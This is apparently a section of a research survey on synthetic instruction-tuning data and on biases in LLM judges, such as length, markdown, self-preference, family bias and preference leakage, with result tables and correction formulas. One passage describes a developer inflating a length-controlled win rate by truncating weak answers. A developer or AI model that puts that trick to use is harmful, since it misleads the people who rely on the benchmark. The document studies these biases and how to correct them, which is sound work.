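| Selected web text | 51,200 | 87.4 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 70.5 |
| Rewritten without selection | 51,200 | 90.5 | 17.4 | 21.5 | 69.7 |
| Selected and rewritten | 51,200 | 91.7 | 16.7 | 19.1 | 69.7 |
| Selected and rewritten | 25,600 | 90.2 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 70.4 |
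| Written by the model alone | 25,600 | 87.6 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 69.9 |

On the original AlpacaEval, rewriting mattered more than selection. Rewritten texts that had not passed the rating step did better than selected texts in their original form, and combining rewriting with selection gave the highest win rate.

### Better content or a preferred style?

The last two rows of the table come from a control experiment. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B-chat the same instructions without the web texts and trained another assistant on its answers. This assistant's win rate was 2.6 points lower than that of the assistant trained on rewritten texts, which suggests that rewriting did not raise the win rate only by making the training answers sound like Llama. Llama's own answers were also longer, averaging 567 tokens against 468 for the rewritten texts, so a preference for length does not easily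 explain the result.

A published example suggests how the web text could help. The instruction was about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra's first tour of Russia and Eastern Europe. The web text gave 1990 as the year of the orchestra's first trip to the Soviet Union and Hungary and listed two recordings. The rewritten version kept these details, while Llama's own answer gave the year as 1971 and listed different recordings.

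But rewriting can also add false content. The model turned a short announcement that Apple had bought the music app Shazam into a long press release, with quotations from the heads of both companies that were not in the source. A judge that does not check the quotations could easily mistake the press release for a more complete answer.

The other results give less support to the idea that rewriting improves content. Accuracy on the four tests was slightly lower after rewriting, with MMLU falling from 62.8 to 61.4. On AlpacaEval 2, the gain from rewriting selected texts disappeared with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, though a small gain remained with Claude 3 Opus. The length adjustment does not explain the GPT-4 Turbo result, because the unadjusted win rate also barely rose, from 11.9% to 12.1%. The advantage over the model's own answers shrank to about 0.1 points with either judge, so Nguyen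 and colleagues have little basis for saying that AlpacaEval 2 confirms it.

They also compared the texts with MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. Two samples of Llama's own answers scored 0.96. Against Llama's answers, the original web texts scored 0.03 and the rewritten texts scored 0.34. Rewriting therefore brought the texts considerably closer to the model's writing but still left a clear difference. However, MAUVE cannot separate style from content.

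The controls therefore suggest that the web texts contributed something beyond Llama's own answers, at least on the original benchmark. They don't show how much of the gain from rewriting came from removing irrelevant material and how much from the new style. To find out, researchers could rewrite each text in both an assistant's style and plain prose, keeping the facts the same, then train an assistant on each version and have people check its answers for errors. All the preference judgements in this study came from language models.

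### Judged quality and accuracy in newer work

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure both how judges rate an assistant and how often it gets checkable answers right. In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on many datasets. They reran instruction backtranslation on the same web pages they used for their own method, WebR, in which a model writes or rewrites every answer. In another method, Magpie, an assistant model generates both the requests and the answers.

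IFEval tests whether an answer follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Accuracy is the average over six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 16.3 | 50.2 |
| Instruction backtranslation | 5.2 | 26.9 | not reported |
| OpenHermes 2.5, a mixed collection | 12.9 | 38.8 | 53.4 |
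| WildChat, people's conversations with ChatGPT | 14.6 | 39.5 | 50.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 33.8 | 49.4 |
| WebR | 25.3 | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Magpie's win rate was more than four times that of instruction backtranslation. Some of this difference could come from style, but the model trained on web text also did worse on IFEval, which doesn't use a judge. Web pages rarely follow detailed instructions, so they give an assistant few examples to learn from. The result also depends on how well the rerun selected its pairs, since unselected web text had already failed in Li and colleagues' experiments.

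Magpie had almost twice OpenHermes's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but was four points less accurate, so a developer who looked only at win rates would have chosen the less accurate assistant. Magpie was even slightly less accurate than the base model, which had none of this training.

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues closely resembles back-and-forth translation. A model generated an instruction from a web text, answered it, and then revised its answer using the text. An assistant trained only on these pairs had a win rate of 33.4%, nearly as high as the 34.2% for the full WebR mixture. But its MMLU score was 52.7, compared with 61.2 for the full mixture and 60.6 for the base model.

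Judged quality and accuracy can also rise together. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) used generated instructions for pre-training instead of a short final stage of training. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates, matched the templates with web documents and filled them in. At least 80% of each answer had to be copied from the document, which keeps the target side mostly human. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of this data scored 33.0% on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers, compared with 24.0% for a model trained on the original documents. GPT-4 Turbo rated the first model's answers better in 63.6% of comparisons.

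The new training data also looked more like the test, because both consist of requests and answers. The comparison with other synthetic data is fairer in this respect. A model trained on generated questions and answers scored 27.1% on MixEval, and one trained on rephrased documents scored 22.8%. The judge ranked these two in the opposite order, preferring the *FineInstructions* model to the question-and-answer model in 76.1% of comparisons and to the rephrased-document model in 65.1%. Patel and colleagues found that filtering the pairs with a judge model helped most on AlpacaEval, as one would expect if judges share some preferences.

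In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had models reason step by step before writing new tasks. Training on these tasks improved results on mathematics and science questions and on AlpacaEval 2. But they used a Qwen model for the mathematics and science questions and a Llama model for AlpacaEval 2, with different training data, so the study does not show whether the same assistant improved on both. For the mathematics data, they discarded a task if the model's most common answer disagreed with the answer generated with the task. For open-ended requests, they relied on a reward model, which scores answers for quality, and had to adjust its scores to stop the answers from growing steadily longer.

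Accuracy gains from generated instructions can be small when no judge is involved. In Shen and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, instruction backtranslation from a human-written dataset gave average scores of 45.6 to 48.0 on four tests, depending on the seed data. The untrained model scored 47.1, and one trained on all the original human pairs scored 53.5. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written tasks with Self-Instruct tasks on three small models, using a stronger model to check the answers in both cases. The human tasks raised average accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points and the Self-Instruct tasks by 0.4 to 0.5.

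Averages can also hide losses in particular skills. Luo and colleagues estimated that a Llama model trained on accumulated synthetic data got better at arithmetic problems about money, which it already handled well, and worse at algebra and scheduling, where it had been weak.

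## Does style raise an assistant's judged quality beyond its ability?

Style can raise the judged quality of distilled assistants, which learn from another model's answers, beyond their ability. In several experiments, their judged quality rose far more than their measured accuracy, because people and LLM judges both give higher scores to answers that are long, tidily formatted and confident. LLM judges also tend to score an assistant higher if it learned from the judge's own output. Their preference for their own text is weaker than early studies suggested, since a strong model often does write the better answer. There is much less evidence about self-aligned assistants such as Humpback, which help generate and select their own training data.

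### High ratings, low accuracy

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported nearly matching its quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such models more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

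The results were very different on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions where an answer counts only if it exactly matches the expected one.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations on many subjects | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers resembling the test, written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on its conversations moved the models' scores further from that, and adding more conversations brought little or no improvement on MMLU or a programming test. Using a larger base model improved both the ratings and the accuracy.

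The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also gave a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 83% of the time when it answered again. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, an imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

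The drop in the Natural Questions score may overstate how much knowledge the model lost. A model trained on conversations may answer in a full sentence, which is marked wrong under exact-match scoring even if the fact is right. The 6,000 targeted examples may also have helped partly by teaching the model to answer in a few words. But the crowd workers' ratings implied near parity with ChatGPT, and no accuracy test showed anything close to that.

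### Correcting for length

Length is the easiest feature of style to measure. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked several models to answer the benchmark's prompts briefly or in as much detail as possible. Against its own standard answers, a version of GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 64.3% when told to be detailed and 22.9% when told to be brief.

They corrected for this with a logistic regression fitted to the judge's verdicts. For a model m, the baseline b and a prompt x, the probability that the judge chooses m's answer is

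P(m wins) = σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ × tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The three terms have separate jobs:

- θₘ − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the two models.
- d is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra sentence counts for less. φₘ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on m.
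- γₓ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and the ψ values allow this difficulty to affect the two models differently.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues ask what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. Then d is 0, tanh(0) is also 0, and the length term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is the average of what remains over all the prompts:

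100 × average of σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

Suppose that on one prompt the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.8 and the length term is +0.4. The judge would choose the model's answer with probability σ(−0.4), or 40%. Without the length term, that probability would be σ(−0.8), or 31%.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers little more than half as long as the baseline's. The correction raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. A fine-tuned Mistral model with longer answers than the baseline fell from 33.2% to 29.7%, which put it slightly behind GPT-4.

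The corrected score was also harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for brief or detailed answers, its win rate now varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the score's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

A developer could still exploit the correction by truncating the answers on which a model does badly, so that the regression attributes their low scores to length. This raised a GPT-4 system's score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φₘ reduced the gain, but the system still reached 12.2%. The method also cannot separate padding from useful detail. Claude 2.1's corrected win rate rose from 18.2% with brief answers to 30.3% with detailed ones, perhaps because the brief answers left out important details.

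Human voters reward style too. In August 2024, the operators of Chatbot Arena introduced style control, which adds answer length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages to the regression that ranks the models. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

### Do judges' scores follow facts, safety and instructions?

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared scores from an LLM judge with results on 19 tests that have known answers, grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The judge's score is the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. All the models below started from the base version of Llama 3 8B. Some had a second stage of training, preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

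| Training data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| Tulu, then preferences | 12.4 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| UltraChat, then preferences | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 |
| Magpie | 18.0 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |
| Magpie, then preferences | 40.8 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 |

Before preference optimisation, the Magpie model had more than four times the Tulu model's win rate but did worse on all three groups of tests. Magpie's answers come from an existing assistant, so this is another case of a distilled model whose style is stronger than its ability. Preference optimisation more than doubled its win rate, while its world knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. Its safety score rose by five points, however, so some of the extra win rate reflected real improvement.

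In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the answers of the highest-scoring model and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. For one version, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand. For the others, they had a language model rewrite the answers without changing any factual claims.

| Change to the answers | Fall in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
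| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge penalised a sarcastic tone about seven times as heavily as a false statement. Sarcasm is the larger change because it runs through the whole answer, while a single wrong fact leaves most of it intact. Even so, a user who relies on that fact would probably consider it the worse fault.

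Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to score separate qualities, and the style score correlated almost perfectly with the overall verdict, at 0.999. This is weaker evidence because each judge gave all the scores itself, so a good general impression could have raised them all, and because the correctness score also correlated with the verdict, at 0.881.

Their summary that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures is too strong. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. These figures are rough because they cover so few models, but they suggest a weak correlation. Users' votes on Chatbot Arena correlated only somewhat better with the same collections, at 0.65 and 0.68.

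### Is good style part of quality?

A well-organised answer is more useful than a muddled one with the same facts, so judges should give some credit for style. Style can also include behaviour that matters. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models became less toxic as they copied ChatGPT's habit of declining some requests, and they followed instructions better than the base models. Judges also agree with people fairly often. Arena-Hard's ranking of the eight leading models correlated at 0.81 with the ranking from users' votes.

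Agreement with human raters is evidence of accuracy only when the raters can check the answers. The crowd workers who compared imitation models with ChatGPT had no special expertise. GPT-4's ratings closely matched theirs, but both could have made the same mistake for the same reason.

A better test gives judges and people the same content in two formats. For *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) wrote pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings and lists. Other pairs contained a short answer and a version almost three times as long that added nothing useful. The scores below are the share of verdicts favoring the markdown or longer version minus the share favoring the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

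| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 of the formatting pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. People may therefore prefer markdown slightly, but most of the judges chose it far more often. Two annotators and 30 pairs are too few to estimate human preference precisely, but the small sample is unlikely to explain a difference of up to 40 points.

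The judges' preference for length was less uniform, and they also responded to completeness. When Soumik cut answers short so that the longer version was more complete, each of the five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

### Do judges prefer their own writing?

A judge may also favour text that resembles what it would have written. For *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. In one task it was asked to choose the better summary, and in another to identify the one it had written. Because the models often changed their answer when the summaries swapped places, the researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the results.

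GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each preferred their own summaries more than the other two models did. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and found the same relationship between recognition and preference.

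They suspect that recognition causes the preference, but they acknowledge that a correlation cannot prove it. Swapping the authors' names on the summaries gave some support for this on one of the two news collections, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary that carried their own name, even though another author had written it. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection.

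A model that prefers its own answer is biased only if that answer is not better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions, which have objectively correct answers, in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. More accurate models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. When exactly one of two answers to a mathematics problem was correct and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, it was right 96.6% of the time.

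When its own answer was wrong, the same model still chose it 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge answers 94 of 100 questions correctly, and chooses its own answer on all 94 and on five of the other six. Then 94 of its 99 votes for itself go to correct answers, but it rejects only one of its six wrong answers.

Those errors still need not come from self-preference. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to spot a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. Whenever a judge had given an inferior answer, they replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured the difference:

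excess = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses the other model's inferior answer)

The opponent's better answer stays the same in both comparisons. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points for the excess.

| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
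| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

These are average probabilities, not counts of verdicts, so they can't be compared with the 86% above. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after the control. On the news summaries that had first suggested the bias, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. However, GPT-5 rather than people decided which summaries were inferior here.

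The average slightly understates the problem, because several of the largest judges kept about a third of their apparent self-preference on some tasks, and developers are more likely to use large models than small ones as judges. However, some of these figures are based on few cases. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, had only 20 inferior answers in mathematics.

The bias can also extend to other models in the judge's family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 models judge each other's answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own text, but each family had both a judge and a contestant. Qwen wrote the best answers, so a Qwen judge could prefer them without being biased. The researchers therefore compared how different judges voted on the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available votes and the other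 judges gave them 54.4%, a family bonus of 7.6 percentage points.

The bonus ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and it did not shrink when the researchers controlled for which answer two human annotators had preferred. Familiarity explains part of it. On average, judges assigned each word of their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned each word of another family's, and adding this measure to the regression reduced the family effect by 61%. BLEU similarly rewards output that resembles a reference, but here the standard is the judge's own word probabilities.

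Recent models differ in whether they rate their own text above other models' text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave its own text an average score of 5.78 and other models' text 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 3.68 and the others' 4.35. These are raw scores, and the apparent self-preference disappeared under the study's controls.

### When the judge also wrote the training data

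In translation, systems trained on natural target text gained the most in BLEU when the reference was also natural. The closest parallel for assistants is a test in which the judge, or a related model, wrote the assistant's training answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the resulting advantage *Preference Leakage*.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. They then paired up these students and had both teachers judge the contest. If Wⱼ(i) is the win rate that teacher j gives to teacher i's student, and Aᵢ is the average of Wᵢ(i) and Wⱼ(i), the leakage score is

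½ × [(Wᵢ(i) − Aᵢ)/Aᵢ + (Wⱼ(j) − Aⱼ)/Aⱼ]

If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher judges, its average win rate is 50% and the score is 20%. Both teachers judge the same answers, so a real difference in quality between the students should not alone produce a high score. The table shows averages over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
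|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in both pairings with Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. Those two may rate similar answers highly, in which case neither would favour its own student over the other's. The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so it does not show which is closer to the truth or how much either overstates a student's ability.

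Leakage grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no safe threshold. It was smallest for mathematics and other questions with a definite answer. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing with Mistral students, leakage fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the student learned only from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers, and to −2.7% when the student only saw four example answers in its prompt.

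Leakage was lower when the judge was related to the teacher model than when the two were the same model. The leakage score was 8.9% for judges from the same series as the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% for more distant relatives such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

When asked whether their own student had written an answer, the judges did about as well as guessing or worse. Recognition, which Panickssery and colleagues suspect causes self-preference, is therefore an unlikely cause here. The teachers had still left clear traces in their students' answers, since a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

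Style is a more likely cause. Li and colleagues had a third language model rewrite the students' answers, keeping the meaning but removing one kind of feature at a time. For GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording, so about half remained even in the best case. For Llama and Gemini, it fell less, from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively. Rewriting also gives both students' answers some of the third model's style, which may be why all three changes reduced leakage.

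### Newer judges and the controls that help

Position bias has nearly disappeared in newer judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that the 2026 judges hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. Length bias can run in either direction. In Soumik's test, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers, while three other judges preferred the longer ones. A fitted correction like that of Dubois and colleagues can handle both cases, because the length effect φₘ can be negative.

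Cheaper judges may bring back old biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict and cost far less to run. In one test, a typical decision model compared two correct answers and chose the clearer one 99% of the time. After a rewrite gave the clearer answer an emotional tone but left it correct, the model chose it only 42% of the time.

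Several controls have some evidence behind them:

- **Calibration against human labels.** Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose its students' answers than wrongly rejected them. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples cut the difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points.
- **A more careful judging procedure.** Soumik had judges score five criteria, reason step by step and repeat the comparison with the answers swapped. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.
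- **A uniform style.** In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting all the answers in one style reduced self-preference. Paraphrasing did not help in Li and colleagues' comparison of remedies, where the difference rose slightly to 18.7 points.
- **Judges from several families.** Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of judges changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel that represented all four families equally.

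Telling the judge to avoid the bias did not help in Li and colleagues' test. The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before a verdict reduces the bias. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. But Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit once they added their control, and the Qwen judges sometimes became more biased.

Small biases matter because leaderboard scores are close. Awuni and colleagues measured an average family bonus of 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent scores in an AlpacaEval 2 top ten. This suggests that an assistant's rank could depend on whose model judges it, but the study's judges were older open models, and this comparison of sizes does not re-rank the assistants.

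### Distilled and self-aligned assistants

The imitation models, the Magpie models and the students in the leakage experiments all learned from another assistant's answers. Humpback instead learned mostly from web text written by people, and its judge, GPT-4, neither wrote nor selected that text. Preference leakage is therefore unlikely to explain Humpback's high win rate. A general preference for assistant-like answers is more plausible, given how Humpback's training texts were selected.

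One of Li and colleagues' experiments comes closer to self-training. They trained a Mistral model on a teacher's answers, had that model answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a fresh copy of Mistral on those answers, so the second student never saw the teacher's own text. Leakage was still 19.3% with the original prompts and 22.3% with new ones, compared with 23.6% for students that learned from the teacher directly. A style that a judge likes can thus remain almost intact after a round of self-training. But that style came from the judge, so the result does not show that a model trained only on its own output would gain the same advantage.

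Self-preference could also bias how a self-aligned assistant selects its training data. Humpback's early versions rated web texts rather than their own answers, so they could not favour their own writing. But if they rated predictable text higher, as Awuni and colleagues found other judges do, they would have tended to keep the human writing that most resembled a model's.
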